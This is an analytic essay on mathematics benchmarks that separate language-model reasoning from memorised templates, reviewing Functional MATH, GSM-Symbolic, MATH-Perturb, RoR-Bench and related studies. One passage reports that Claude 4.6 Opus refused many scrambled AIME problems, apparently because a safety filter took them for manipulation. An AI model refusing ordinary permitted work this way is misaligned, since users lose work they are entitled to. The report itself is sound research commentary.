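In *Functional Benchmarks for Robust Evaluation of Reasoning Performance, and the Reasoning Gap*, Srivastava, M B and colleagues (2024) wrote code for 2,060 of the 5,000 test problems in MATH. The code for each problem draws the values, writes out the text and calculates the answer. Running all the code once produces a fresh set of problems, called a snapshot. The team published three snapshots but kept the code private, so that they could issue new snapshots as old ones leaked into training data.

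One problem is to find the probability that the two E's are not adjacent when the letters of SIXTEEN are arranged at random. The answer is 5/7. For any word of n letters with two E's, the answer is (n − 2)/n, so the code generates words of different lengths. GPT-4 solved the original and one of the three new versions.

Srivastava and colleagues counted a problem as solved only if the model answered the original and all three new versions correctly. GPT-4 solved 1,299 of the 5,000 originals (26%), but only 541 problems (11%) by the stricter standard. The researchers called this relative fall the reasoning gap, which was 58% for GPT-4 and up to 80% for other models. They interpreted a gap of 0% as true reasoning and a gap of 100% as full memorisation.

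That interpretation is too strong. A model that gets each version right 80% of the time, with random errors, would answer all three new versions correctly for only about half of the originals it had solved, since 0.8³ is about 0.51. It would have a gap of about 49% without having memorised anything. Srivastava and colleagues partly answer this objection, because the gap was already close to its final size with one snapshot. But they used simple prompts that did not ask for step-by-step working, and they expected better prompting to narrow the gap.

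Some problems reveal more than the totals. The answer key in MATH gives 1 as the only solution of √(3x + 6) = x + 2, although −2 is also a solution. Srivastava and colleagues found models whose answers matched flawed entries like this one, but the matches disappeared when the researchers corrected and varied the problems. A model that gives only 1 could have missed −2 on its own or recalled the answer key.

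Another example is less convincing. GPT-4 solved a problem about multiplying the numbers on two spinners, then replied "NO SOLUTION" to every new version, which was the reply the prompt specified for problems it couldn't answer. Srivastava and colleagues concluded that its original success was spurious. However, their code draws much larger numbers than the original spinners had, and it sometimes adds extra numbers to the first spinner while the text still describes four sections. "NO SOLUTION" may have been the right reply to some of these problems.

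Changing the numbers can also fail to expose a model that relies on a memorised template. In another MATH problem, the solver has to find the smallest positive n for which n² − n + 41 and the next value of the same polynomial share a factor greater than 1. The answer is 41. No model solved the new versions, which suggests that the models had memorised that number. But a model that had instead memorised the rule that the answer is the constant term would be right whenever the constant is an odd prime. A tester could detect this by changing the constant to 35, for which the answer is 5.

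### GSM-Symbolic

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, built generators for 100 GSM8K problems and drew 50 versions of each. They tested 25 models, which saw eight solved examples before each question. They also made harder versions with extra clauses, and versions with a clause that has no bearing on the answer. These are the percentages correct for four of the models:

| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | One irrelevant clause |
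|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Most models did somewhat worse with new names and numbers, though GPT-4o's accuracy hardly changed. Changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing the names. Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that the models were incapable of genuine logical reasoning and instead tried to reproduce solution steps from their training data.

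Adding clauses to a problem does not quite keep the method the same, because the solver has to extend it. In one problem, a call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour costs $31. If the price drops again to $0.30 after 25 minutes, an hour costs $24, and a 25% discount on bills over $10 reduces this to $18. The extra steps also create more chances for mistakes, so a lower score could come from either difficulty. Mirzadeh and colleagues also trained Phi-3.5 on 10,000 problems with one extra clause. It became slightly better at such problems and worse at those with two, as one would expect if it had learned a template.

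### The dispute over the fall in scores

Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, re-analysed the published scores. For 21 of the 25 models, the difference in score between the original and new problems could be due to chance. Of the other four, three did worse on the new problems and one did better. Across all 25 models, there was weak evidence of a general fall in scores.

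Ivanova and colleagues also noticed that the new numbers were often larger. The generator for the toy problem draws between 85 and 200 bouncy balls, where the original has 14, so it cannot produce the original problem. They estimated from Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy on plain addition that the model would get all the arithmetic in this problem right 82.1% of the time with the published ranges and 86.6% with more suitable ones. This 4.5-point difference is most of the model's 5.9-point drop across the benchmark, but it comes from a single generator, and the other 99 may have had better ranges.

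In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accepted that their results are not statistically significant under these assumptions, but rejected the assumptions. Ivanova and colleagues had treated each answer as a toss of a weighted coin. Mirzadeh and colleagues argued that someone who understands a problem will solve it whatever the people in it are called, and someone who doesn't will keep failing. A model that solved the original should therefore solve every version with different names, but Gemma2-9b did not.

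This reply changes the question from whether scores fell to whether answers were consistent. It is somewhat persuasive for name changes, which don't change the arithmetic. But a solver can be inconsistent without using a template. A tired student who understands the toy problem will sometimes get it wrong too, although Mirzadeh and colleagues think this is very rare with such easy problems.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the open models, using an analysis that allows for differences in problem difficulty. Eight models had significantly different scores on the new versions. The numbers in the new versions were larger on the whole, and after Długosz and colleagues adjusted for this, four of the eight differences were no longer significant. One model, phi-2, stopped doing worse when it wrote a program to do its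 arithmetic. The researchers found no explanation for the differences in Gemma2-9b and Mathstral-7B except that the models were reproducing patterns from their training data.

The data on Gemma2-9b's arithmetic support the same conclusion. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that 98.9% of its written calculations were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new versions. In a problem with four calculations, that difference would lower the score by about 2 points, but the score fell by 8. GSM-Symbolic therefore probably detected reliance on stored patterns, but only in a couple of small models from 2024, so it doesn't support a conclusion about language models in general.

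### Irrelevant clauses

The results for problems with irrelevant clauses held up better. Ivanova and colleagues found that every model did significantly worse on these problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

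The right method for this problem is the same with or without the clause, but the solver has to judge that the clause doesn't matter. Mirzadeh and colleagues observed that models often multiplied when a problem contained the word "discount", whatever the context, which looks like a template triggered by a word. Giving most models eight solved versions of the same problem without the clause did not help.

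A more charitable explanation is that the models treated the clause as if it were there for a reason. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tested this with GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released their problems with irrelevant clauses, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 new ones. Scores fell about as much as in 2024. GPT-5.5 then judged only 117 of the clauses irrelevant. On those 117 problems, scores fell by at most 2 points, which could easily be due to chance.

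The filtering may have removed too much. One of the clauses rejected as ambiguous gives the weight of the same bags last season, which a careful reader would not use for this season's bags. If language models tend to use every number in a problem, a language model acting as judge will tend to call a clause ambiguous in just the cases where that tendency causes mistakes. Some of the original problems are also unambiguous. One gives today's prices for school supplies and the fact that prices were 10% lower last year. To work out what Liam should pay now, o1-preview took 10% off today's prices.

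The experiment shows that recent models can ignore a clearly irrelevant clause. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, found something similar with 4,473 altered versions of the same 100 GSM8K problems. Irrelevant sentences pushed GPT-4o-mini below 80% of its normal accuracy, while Gemini 2.5 Flash handled them well. The stronger models also handled rewording, typing errors and layout changes. All four models fell below 80% of their normal accuracy when Golsefid added instructions that conflicted with the task, but that tests which instructions a model follows and has little to do with its mathematics.

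### Scrambled text

Another way to keep the method is to disguise a problem's text without changing its mathematics. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) does this to problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a competition for strong high-school students in the United States. It uses 13 kinds of change, each made by a program that follows a fixed rule and can reverse it.

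Some changes affect the wording, such as putting "not not" before numbers and adjectives or adding a note that "most" now means "least". Others reverse the order of the sentences, the words or the letters in each word. Three mix in a second problem, by lines, words or single characters. The rest arrange the text in a grid, for example in a zigzag or around the edge of a rectangle. Except with "not not", the prompt explained the change, and the model had to restore the text before solving the problem.

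Golikov and colleagues tested eight models. On average, GPT-5.4 lost 3% of its accuracy and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%. Two smaller open models, Nemotron-7B and Qwen3-30B, lost 53% and 47%. Claude 4.6 Opus lost 52%, but mainly because it refused to answer. The researchers suspect that its safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attempt to manipulate the model.

These falls in score probably come more from trouble reading the text than from trouble with the mathematics. All the models handled changes to the wording fairly well, but the open models did badly when the change broke words into separate letters. Language models process text in tokens, which are often whole words or parts of words, so scattered letters are hard for them to put back together. On the 2024 problems, with the mathematics unchanged, Gemini scored 99% when the text snaked along the rows of a grid but 65% when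 it snaked up and down the columns.

Golikov and colleagues limited each answer to 32,000 tokens and counted unfinished answers as wrong. Some models reached this limit. Nemotron-7B used 27,000 tokens on average on the rectangle problems and solved none of them. Because the score depends only on the final answer, it doesn't show whether a model restored the problem correctly before failing to solve it. Grading the restored text separately would show this.

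In a second experiment, Golikov and colleagues removed the scrambling and gave the models several ordinary problems in one prompt, scoring only the last. The open models did worse on that problem than when it was the only one in the prompt. The long working on the earlier problems must have caused the drop, because the last problem itself had not changed. Neither experiment gives much information about whether a model knows what the steps of a method are for.

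### Passing with a stored method

Hong, Wu and colleagues also varied the numbers in *Benchmarking LLMs’ Mathematical Reasoning with Unseen Random Variables Questions*, but tested newer models than Functional MATH had. They wrote 230 generators, each of which produced five versions of its problem. Half were based on MATH problems, and half on problems from LeetCode, a website for practising programming, that they had reworded as mathematics. Besides average accuracy, they recorded how often a model solved all five versions, and how often it solved the original but at most one of the five.

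The last measure is the most useful for finding stored answers, because a model with an unreliable method would usually solve more than one new version. On the MATH problems, o3-mini scored 97.4% on the originals and 92.5% on the new versions, and it solved all five versions of 82.6% of the problems. On 7 of the 115 problems (6.1%), it solved the original and at most one new version. DeepSeek-R1 had the same accuracy on the new versions and the same number of such problems. If the seven problems were the same for both models, faulty or unusually hard versions would be a more likely cause than memory.

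Hong and colleagues chose LeetCode because models were unlikely to have met its problems in this reworded form. o3-mini still scored 82.6% on the originals and 77.6% on the new versions, and GPT-4o scored 61.7% and 50.1%. The scores should have been about equal if the rewording had removed the advantage of the originals. Either the models could still use stored answers despite the rewording, or the random values made the problems harder. Hong and colleagues tried to keep the difficulty constant and reported no significant increase in calculation errors.

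One of their MATH problems shows what even a perfect score would not establish. Triangle ABC has a right angle at B, with AB = 10 and BC = 24, so AC = 26. The solver must find the cosine of angle ABM, where M is the midpoint of AC. The midpoint of a right triangle's longest side is equally far from all three corners, so MA = MB, and angle ABM equals the angle at A. Its cosine is therefore AB/AC, or 5/13.

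A solver who has memorised "divide AB by AC" will get every new version right, because the generator changes the numbers but keeps the method the same. Correct answers to the new versions therefore rule out a memorised answer but not a memorised method.

Suppose instead that BM meets AC at a right angle, so M is no longer the midpoint. Angle ABM is then equal to the angle at C, and its cosine is BC/AC, or 12/13. The problem looks much the same, and a solver who relies on the memorised rule will still answer 5/13. A solver who knows that the rule depends on M being the midpoint has a reason to work out the angle again.

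### Changing the rule

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu et al., 2023) tested language models on familiar tasks after changing a convention behind them, such as the number base in arithmetic. *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023) describes the design with a function f that turns an input x into an output y under a set of assumptions w, written f_w(x) = y. The tester changes w and keeps the task and the input the same.

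For instance, 36 + 27 is 63 in base ten but 64 in base nine, where 6 + 7 makes one nine and four units. As with borrowing in base eight, a solver who keeps using ten gets a wrong answer that looks valid, in this case 63.

A model may also fail because it has not understood the new convention, so Wu and colleagues included a separate comprehension check. A suitable question for base nine would be which number comes after 38. The answer is 40, and a model that answers 39 has used a digit that does not exist in base nine.

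Wu and colleagues tested models including GPT-4, Claude and PaLM-2 on 11 tasks. The models did substantially worse under the changed conventions, whether or not the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. They usually still did better than chance, so they had some general ability. GPT-4 lost accuracy on the tasks even though it mostly passed the comprehension checks. Wu and colleagues concluded that the models' abstract ability to do the tasks was limited.

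One objection is that the models had less practice with the changed tasks. Someone who understands why we carry will still be slower and make more mistakes in base nine. The comprehension check does not remove this problem, because a model can understand a rule without applying it reliably.

Wrong answers can help distinguish a model that lacks practice from one that is running the base-ten procedure unchanged. The first should make many kinds of mistakes, such as forgetting to carry or adding two digits wrongly, while the second should keep giving the base-ten answer, 63. A model that gives 40 as the number after 38 but still answers 63 has the information it needs and doesn't use it when adding. Testers should therefore count base-ten answers separately from other mistakes.

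*A2RBench* (2026), a benchmark of abstract puzzles, measures how much accuracy falls when different symbols replace the familiar ones, and treats the fall as a sign that a model relies too heavily on the familiar symbols. Replacing the symbols doesn't change a puzzle's rules if the relations between the symbols stay the same, so the old method still works once the model translates the new symbols into the old ones. Such a puzzle is a same-method variant, like an AIME problem in which "most" means "least". It can show that a model depends on appearances, but it can't show that the model knows why the method includes a given step.

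Language models have improved a great deal since 2023, so the scores Wu and colleagues reported do not show what current models can do. A model may also have trained on base-nine addition, in which case it can solve a new example with a method it has already learned.

A tester could instead use a less familiar rule, such as doing addition before multiplication when there are no brackets. Then 4 × x + 2 = 12 means 4 × (x + 2) = 12, so x = 1. Solving an equation means undoing the last operation first. The usual method subtracts 2 first because the 2 is normally added last, and it gives x = 2.5. Under the new rule the multiplication comes last, so the solver should divide by 4 first.

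As in base eight, a solver can also get this right by adding the missing brackets to turn the problem into a familiar one, 4(x + 2) = 12. To find out whether the solver reasoned about which operation to undo first, the tester would have to look at the working or ask why the solver divided first.

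## Variants on which the familiar method fails

On a method-breaking variant, the solver has to recognise that the familiar method won't produce the answer, even with adjustments, and then find a different one. A solver may reject the familiar method and still not find another, so a low score on these variants is weak evidence that the solver is following a template unless the tester also knows how many of the wrong answers are carry-over errors, which come from using the familiar method anyway.

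### MATH-Perturb

In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) chose 279 problems from the hardest of MATH's five levels and made two variants of each. The simple variant changes something inessential, usually a number, so the original method still works. The hard variant looks much the same, but its change should make the original method useless. Comparing the two sets helps separate the effect of that change from the effect of seeing a new problem.

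Twelve PhD students wrote the variants. They changed the text as little as possible and made sure that the answer changed too, so that a model couldn't score by recalling the original answer. For a hard variant, they might raise the degree of a polynomial, make a number too large for the solver to list every case, or remove a symmetry that the original solution relied on. A second annotator checked each answer, and the team rechecked every problem on which o1-mini disagreed with the answer key. They then tested 18 models without letting them run code, because a brute-force program could easily solve many of the problems. These are the percentages correct for six of the models:

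| Model | Original | Simple variants | Hard variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.27 | 94.98 | 78.49 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.47 | 91.04 | 78.14 |
| GPT-4o | 67.03 | 62.01 | 39.43 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.52 | 58.42 | 38.71 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.56 | 31.54 | 10.04 |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.15 | 7.53 | 5.73 |

Huang and colleagues highlight drops in accuracy of 16.49 points for o1-mini and 12.9 for Gemini between the simple and hard sets. Measured from the original problems, the drops would be 15.78 and 14.33 points. The simple set is the better baseline, because the originals had been public for years and models may have trained on them. But a drop from either baseline could simply mean that the hard variants are more difficult. *RIDE* (2025) found that even GPT-5 loses accuracy on problems rewritten to be harder.

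MetaMath-13B, whose developers built its training data from GSM8K and MATH, shows how memorised solutions can affect these scores. Of the 279 original problems, 164 come from MATH's training set and 115 from its test set. MetaMath solved 32% of the training originals but only 5% of the test originals and 7% of the simple variants of the training problems. The stronger models show no similar gap on the hard set. For instance, o1-mini solved 79% of the hard variants made from training problems and 77% of those made from test problems. Its errors on the hard set therefore don't seem to come from having memorised particular training problems, unless it had also trained on the test problems.

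### Two examples of carrying over

In one of the original problems, ten people sit at a round table and three of them, picked at random, give a presentation. The solver has to find the probability that the three sit in consecutive seats. There are 120 ways to pick three people, and 10 of these are consecutive, one for each person who could be in the middle. The answer is 10/120, or 1/12.

In the hard variant, the three people present in a specific order. The first presenter must sit next to the second, and the second next to the third, so the second presenter sits between the other two. There are 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 ways to pick three people in order. Any of the ten people can present second, and the two neighbours can then present first and third in either order, which makes 20 ways. The probability is 20/720, or 1/36.

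Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes stated correctly that the three must sit in consecutive seats, but then solved the original problem and answered 1/12. Huang and colleagues gave it the variant 20 times, and this error accounted for three of its ten wrong answers. The other seven had different causes, even though the researchers chose the problem to illustrate memorisation.

Whether this variant breaks the method is also debatable, because a solver can keep the original answer and multiply it by 1/3, the chance that the person in the middle presents second. That small adjustment makes this a changed-rule variant.

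The other example has the same feature. The original problem is to find every integer n for which ⌊n²/4⌋ − ⌊n/2⌋² = 2, where the brackets mean rounding down. If n is even, the left side is 0. If n = 2m + 1, the left side is m, so m = 2 and n = 5. The hard variant replaces the denominators 4 and 2 with 9 and 3, and asks for the smallest n. The solver must now consider three remainders instead of two, and finds that only 10 and 13 work, so the answer is 10.

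o1-mini answered correctly in 15 of 20 attempts, and in the other five it gave all the values of n instead of the smallest. Huang and colleagues call this memorisation, since the original problem asked for every value. But in the attempt they print, o1-mini had adapted the method correctly and found both 10 and 13. What it carried over was the question, so the mistake is poor evidence that it knew the method only as a template.

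### Counting carry-over errors

To estimate how common such errors are, Huang and colleagues looked at problems where a model failed the hard variant but solved the original or the simple variant. There were 56 of these for o1-mini. They read 20 wrong answers and attributed 40% to memorisation. The figure was 25% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The remaining errors included miscalculations, missing cases and unjustified claims.

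Twenty errors is a small sample. If 8 of 20 randomly chosen errors are of one kind, the 95% Wilson interval, a standard calculation for small samples, puts the true share between roughly 22% and 61%. The same calculation for Claude gives 11% to 47%. These ranges overlap too much to support the researchers' suggestion that memorisation accounts for more of the errors in stronger models.

The 40% estimate implies that o1-mini carried the old method over on about 22 of its 56 problems, with a range from 12 to 34. That is 8% of the whole set, so the weakness is significant, but o1-mini usually did not make this mistake.

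Huang and colleagues also counted how often a model's wrong answer to a variant was the correct answer to the original problem. This second measure doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation of the working. For o1-mini, this happened in 9 of 60 errors on the hard set (15%) and in none of its 14 errors on the simple set. This difference suggests that o1-mini's matches are not just coincidence. Llama-3.1-8B gave the original answer in about 7% of its errors on both sets, so its matches aren't evidence that it has particular trouble abandoning a method.

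The 15% probably misses many carry-over errors. A hard variant may contain new numbers as well as a new condition, and the old method then gives an answer that matches neither the original answer nor the correct one. If the annotators had worked out this answer for each variant where the old method yields one, they could have checked all 60 errors against it instead of judging 20 by eye.

### Showing the model the original solution

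Huang and colleagues also tested the effect of including the original problem and its solution in the prompt. On the simple set, where the same method works, this helped as expected, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 58% to 83%. On the hard set, the solution might supply a useful idea or lead the model to copy a method that no longer applies.

For o1-mini, the two effects cancelled out. With the original solution in the prompt, it solved 24 hard variants that it had previously missed, and missed 24 that it had previously solved. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 57 and lost 27, which raised its score from 39% to 49%. Of the 18 models, 12 scored higher on the hard set with the original solution, three scored the same and three scored lower.

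The researchers attribute the losses to the model being misled, but some must come from ordinary inconsistency. A model that solves the seating problem in half of its attempts will often get it right on one attempt and wrong on the next, even with the same prompt. To isolate the harm from being misled, a tester would have to subtract the number of losses that occur when the model retries the same prompt.

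A further comparison suggests that the original solution does more good than harm. Huang and colleagues gave 15 of the models a solved problem picked at random from the same branch of mathematics. On the hard set, 14 of them did better with the original problem's solution than with the random one. This makes more sense if many of the hard variants resemble the seating problem, where the old solution contains most of the new one, than if they have little in common with their originals.

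### Newer models

All of these models date from 2024 or earlier. Later results on the same problems include those of some small open models, which Wizwand's *Mathematical Problem Solving on MATH-Perturb MP-hard* lists under February 2026. The best of them scored 56.3% on the hard set and, according to Wizwand's *Mathematical Problem Solving on MATH-Perturb MP-simple*, 72.8% on the simple set. The gap is about as large as o1-mini's, but both scores are lower, so they don't show whether leading models have improved.

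More recent models have a similar weakness in another subject. Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, tested models on textbook problems about the atmosphere. The models had to write a program to calculate each answer, so arithmetic slips are an unlikely explanation for their failures. The best model, GPT-5.5, solved 97.6% of the ordinary problems. Changing the numbers or the wording did not significantly affect any model's results. But when the conditions of a problem ruled out the usual method, even strong models often used it anyway, sometimes despite explicit instructions not to.

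### Teaching a method and then breaking it

Outsiders rarely know which methods a commercial model has learned, so Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, taught a model the methods before testing it. They rewarded Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, for correct answers on 1,000 problems that a standard method solves, then tested it on problems from the same family that require a different approach. The experiment covered seven families.

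One family of problems involves finding the roots of polynomials. The standard method is to try every fraction whose numerator divides the constant term and whose denominator divides the leading coefficient. For −36x³ + 272x² − 412x − 240 = 0, this gives the roots 3, 5 and −4/9. The method fails on one of the test problems, x⁵ + 10x³ + 20x − 4 = 0, because the only candidates are ±1, ±2 and ±4, and none of them is a root.

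Substituting x = t − 2/t turns the equation into t⁵ − 32/t⁵ = 4, which is a quadratic in t⁵ with solutions 8 and −4. Both give the same real root, x = 2^(3/5) − 2^(2/5), or about 0.196.

This variant clearly breaks the method, because no adjustment to the list of fractions will produce that root. As with 27 − 52 in base ten, the old method gives no answer, so the tester has none to look for as a sign that the model carried the method over.

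Training greatly improved the model's performance on the familiar problems, by 56 points in the matrix-rank family. On the problems that needed a new approach, its accuracy stayed low, often at 0%. The one notable gain was 10 points, but Sun and colleagues read the working and found that the model was still using the old method and had succeeded only on variants simple enough for that method to work.

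Scores near zero are hard to interpret, though, because the trained model may have abandoned the old method without finding another that works. The untrained model usually solved less than 20% of these problems, and few people would think of substituting t − 2/t without having seen the trick.

On matrix rank problems that called for a new approach, the model's accuracy fell from 70% before training to 40% after it practised the standard method. It evidently had some way of solving many of these problems and became worse at using it. This is the best evidence in *OMEGA* that learning one method can displace another, but it comes from one of seven problem families, and the scores alone don't show that the new errors were carry-over errors.

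The same kind of training could transfer well when the method did not change. On a family of logic puzzles where the untrained model scored about 30%, training on easy puzzles raised accuracy by 61 percentage points on other easy puzzles and by 53 on harder ones. The model seems to have learned a procedure for these puzzles that it could extend to larger cases.

### Elementary problems with one condition changed

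Both benchmarks use difficult mathematics, so a model may fail because it cannot solve the new problem by any method. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Recitation over Reasoning*, made this less likely by altering very easy problems. Their benchmark, RoR-Bench, contains 158 pairs of text problems in Chinese. Seventeen annotators collected puzzles and school exercises from the internet, then changed a condition in each so that it needed a completely different solution, keeping the wording as close to the original as they could.

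In one original problem, a boat that travels at 15 km/h in still water takes 8 hours to sail downstream from A to B, with a current of 3 km/h. The solver must find how long the return trip takes. The boat travels downstream at 18 km/h, so the distance is 144 km. It travels back upstream at 12 km/h, so the return trip takes 12 hours.

In the altered version, the boat drifts from A to B at the speed of the current, so it covers only 24 km and the return trip takes 2 hours. OpenAI's o1 still calculated a distance of 144 km and answered 12 hours. This is a carry-over error in the strict sense, and lack of ability can't explain it, because the new problem is no harder than the old one.

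Each model attempted every problem five times, and GPT-4o compared the answers with the key. These are some of the average scores, including the results of a further experiment in which the prompt guaranteed that the problem was correct and told the model to take it literally:

| Model | Original | Altered | Altered, with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.5 | 22.7 | 26.3 |
| o1 | 86.1 | 29.9 | 41.0 |
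| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 81.9 | 20.9 | 31.9 |
| GPT-4.5 | 80.9 | 26.6 | 37.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3 | 26.8 | 35.4 |

Yan and colleagues added the instruction to test whether the models were treating the changed words as typing errors and solving the problem that the user probably meant. The improvement suggests that they sometimes did this, but most of the fall in scores remained. The instruction also lowered Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the original problems from 82% to 44%, partly because the model became too literal. When a problem asked whether a game was fair, the model replied that the problem hadn't defined fairness.

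Nine leading models scored about 5 points higher on average on the altered problems when they were shown the original problem and its solution. As with MATH-Perturb, the old solution helped the models slightly more than it misled them.

Yan and colleagues did not count carry-over errors separately. The low scores and the boat example make it likely that these errors were common, but flaws in the problems probably caused some of the losses. In one original puzzle, four people who need 1, 2, 5 and 10 minutes to swim across a river share a ring that holds two, and everyone must get across within 17 minutes. In the altered version, the three fastest can swim without the ring. The answer key has the two slowest share the ring while the others swim, which takes 10 minutes. The familiar solution, in which someone keeps bringing the ring back, is slower than necessary but still correct, because it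 gets everyone across in 17 minutes. However, GPT-4o had instructions never to question the key.

Altered conditions also mislead people, though less often. In *Exploring the Compositional Deficiency of Large Language Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2024), students solved 97.6% of ordinary problems and 83.8% of problems containing a trap. When they knew that there might be a trap, they solved 95.1%. The problems differed from those in RoR-Bench, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but a warning seems to have removed most of the students' difficulty and only a small part of the models'.

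### Overlooking a condition or overriding it

A solver who answers 12 hours may not have noticed the word "drifts", or may have noticed it and used the familiar method anyway. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, tried to distinguish these two mistakes. They describe a version of Fibonacci's rabbit puzzle in which the first pair is permanently infertile, so the population never grows. One model considered this condition, decided it must mean "temporarily infertile", and produced the usual Fibonacci sequence.

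Jang and colleagues' benchmark includes 84 altered competition problems. For each answer, they had a language model read the first 15 paragraphs of the working and judge whether the solver had understood the new condition. They then calculated accuracy using only the answers that passed this check.

QwQ-32B is related to Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct but writes much longer working before it answers. On the 34 problems based on the AIME, QwQ recognised the new condition in 82% of its answers, compared with 76% for Qwen2.5. When the models recognised the condition, however, QwQ reached the correct answer in only 49% of cases, compared with 59% for Qwen2.5. This would be consistent with QwQ understanding the condition and then returning to the familiar solution, but each accuracy figure has a margin of error of about seven points, so the difference in accuracy could be due to chance.

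To look for the drift, Jang and colleagues used a program that scores text similarity to compare each paragraph of the working with a reference solution to the original problem and one to the altered problem. They recorded the share of paragraphs closer to the original solution. Accuracy changed little until this share reached about 40%, then fell sharply. Among the long-working models, the share also tended to grow as the working went on.

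This comparison helps find carry-over of the old method when that method doesn't lead to a predictable answer, but it is imprecise. Solutions to nearly identical problems share much of their vocabulary, and a paragraph that considers the old method only to reject it may still count as closer to the original solution.

### Problems with no answer

A tester can also alter a problem so that it has no solution. Suppose two cars start 300 km apart and drive towards each other at 60 and 70 km/h. They meet after 300/130, or about 2.3, hours. If they drive away from each other instead, they never meet, and the solver should point this out. Such variants are useful because the solver doesn't need to know another method, and a solver that divides 300 by 130 has clearly made a carry-over error.

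RoR-Bench contains 32 text problems that have no solution. Without extra help, none of the nine leading models that Yan and colleagues highlight identified more than 15% of them as unsolvable. When the prompt included an instruction to take the problem literally and a worked example of another impossible problem, GPT-4.5 improved from 13% to 58% and o1 from 14% to 41%, but DeepSeek-R1 improved only from 3% to 11%.

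GPT-4.5 must have been able to recognise many of these problems as impossible, but it did not check for this. Training problems nearly always have answers, so a model may learn to treat every problem as solvable. A student might do the same in an exam, where questions also nearly always have answers. Failing to point out that a problem is impossible is therefore weaker evidence that a model is following a template than applying the old method to a problem with a different answer.

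A later test, *GSM-Plus-BN* (2026), is a Bangla version of a benchmark that alters GSM8K problems in several ways, including by leaving out a fact that the solver needs. Open models scored between 6.6% and 31.8% on problems with a missing fact, while the best of them scored almost 90% on reworded problems. The models probably struggled to notice that a fact was missing. *GSM-Plus-BN* instead attributes the low scores to poor reasoning on complex problems with many steps, but removing a fact doesn't add any steps.

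Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?*, used 164 competition problems with an added premise that contradicts the rest of the problem, and measured how often a model still gives the answer to the original problem. Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, did not point out the contradiction in any of its 274 answers. In 44% of them it gave the original answer, which is a clear carry-over error. The other 56% failed in some other way.

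Another small model, Qwen3.5-4B, was still working when it reached the limit of about 16,000 tokens in 79% of its attempts. It may have detected that something was wrong and kept trying to resolve it, or it may have been stuck without identifying the cause. Marking these attempts simply as wrong would group them with Skywork's repeated answers, which are much stronger evidence of a template.

Ishraq and colleagues then tested whether familiarity makes contradictions harder to notice. They took 177 olympiad problems that Qwen3.5-4B could solve, altered them to contain a contradiction, and told the model that it could decline to answer. They measured familiarity by how well the model predicted each problem's wording. The model detected the contradiction in 23% of attempts on the most familiar fifth of the problems and in 39% on the least familiar fifth. This difference would be expected if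 a familiar problem triggers a stored method before the model has checked the conditions. However, problem length explains part of the difference. Among problems of similar length, the link with familiarity was weaker and could be due to chance.

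## How flexibility is measured in students

An altered problem can show whether a solver will adjust or abandon a method that no longer works. But many ordinary problems can be solved by several methods, and a solver can get full marks after considering only one. Hästö and Star (2023), in *Strategic flexibility in university mathematics*, give the example of (x + 1)(2x − 3) = 0. A product is zero only if one of its factors is zero, so the solutions are −1 and 3/2. Yet students often multiply out the brackets and apply the quadratic formula to 2x² − x − 3 = 0. They get the same answers with much more work, which suggests that they don't see why a factorised equation is useful.

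Star counted flexibility as a sign of deep procedural knowledge because choosing well between methods requires knowing the strengths and limits of each and noticing which features of the problem favour one. Flexibility is also easier to observe than comprehension, because a student's written working shows which method they used but rarely whether they understood it.

### Knowing, judging and using

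Procedural flexibility means knowing several strategies for a type of problem and choosing the one that suits the particular problem. For example, 3(x + 1) = 15 can be solved by the standard method, which starts by expanding the bracket, or by first dividing both sides by 3 to get x + 1 = 5. Garcia Coppersmith and Star (2022), in *A Complicated Relationship*, call dividing first arguably better because it takes fewer steps and uses the fact that 3 is a factor of 15.

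For the equation 3(x + 1) = 16, dividing first takes one line fewer than expanding, but it introduces a fraction immediately, so it isn't clearly easier. A student who always divides first, without looking at the numbers, may be following a rule as mechanical as "always expand".

A student may know both methods without seeing that one suits the equation better, or may see this when asked but still expand out of habit. Researchers therefore distinguish between knowing several strategies, judging which is best for a given problem, and using that one unprompted. *Measures of Potential Flexibility and Practical Flexibility in Equation Solving* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2017) cites two earlier experiments in which students learned several ways to solve equations. On a later test, they used the shorter ones on only 22% of the problems in one experiment and 9% in the other.

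### A test in three phases

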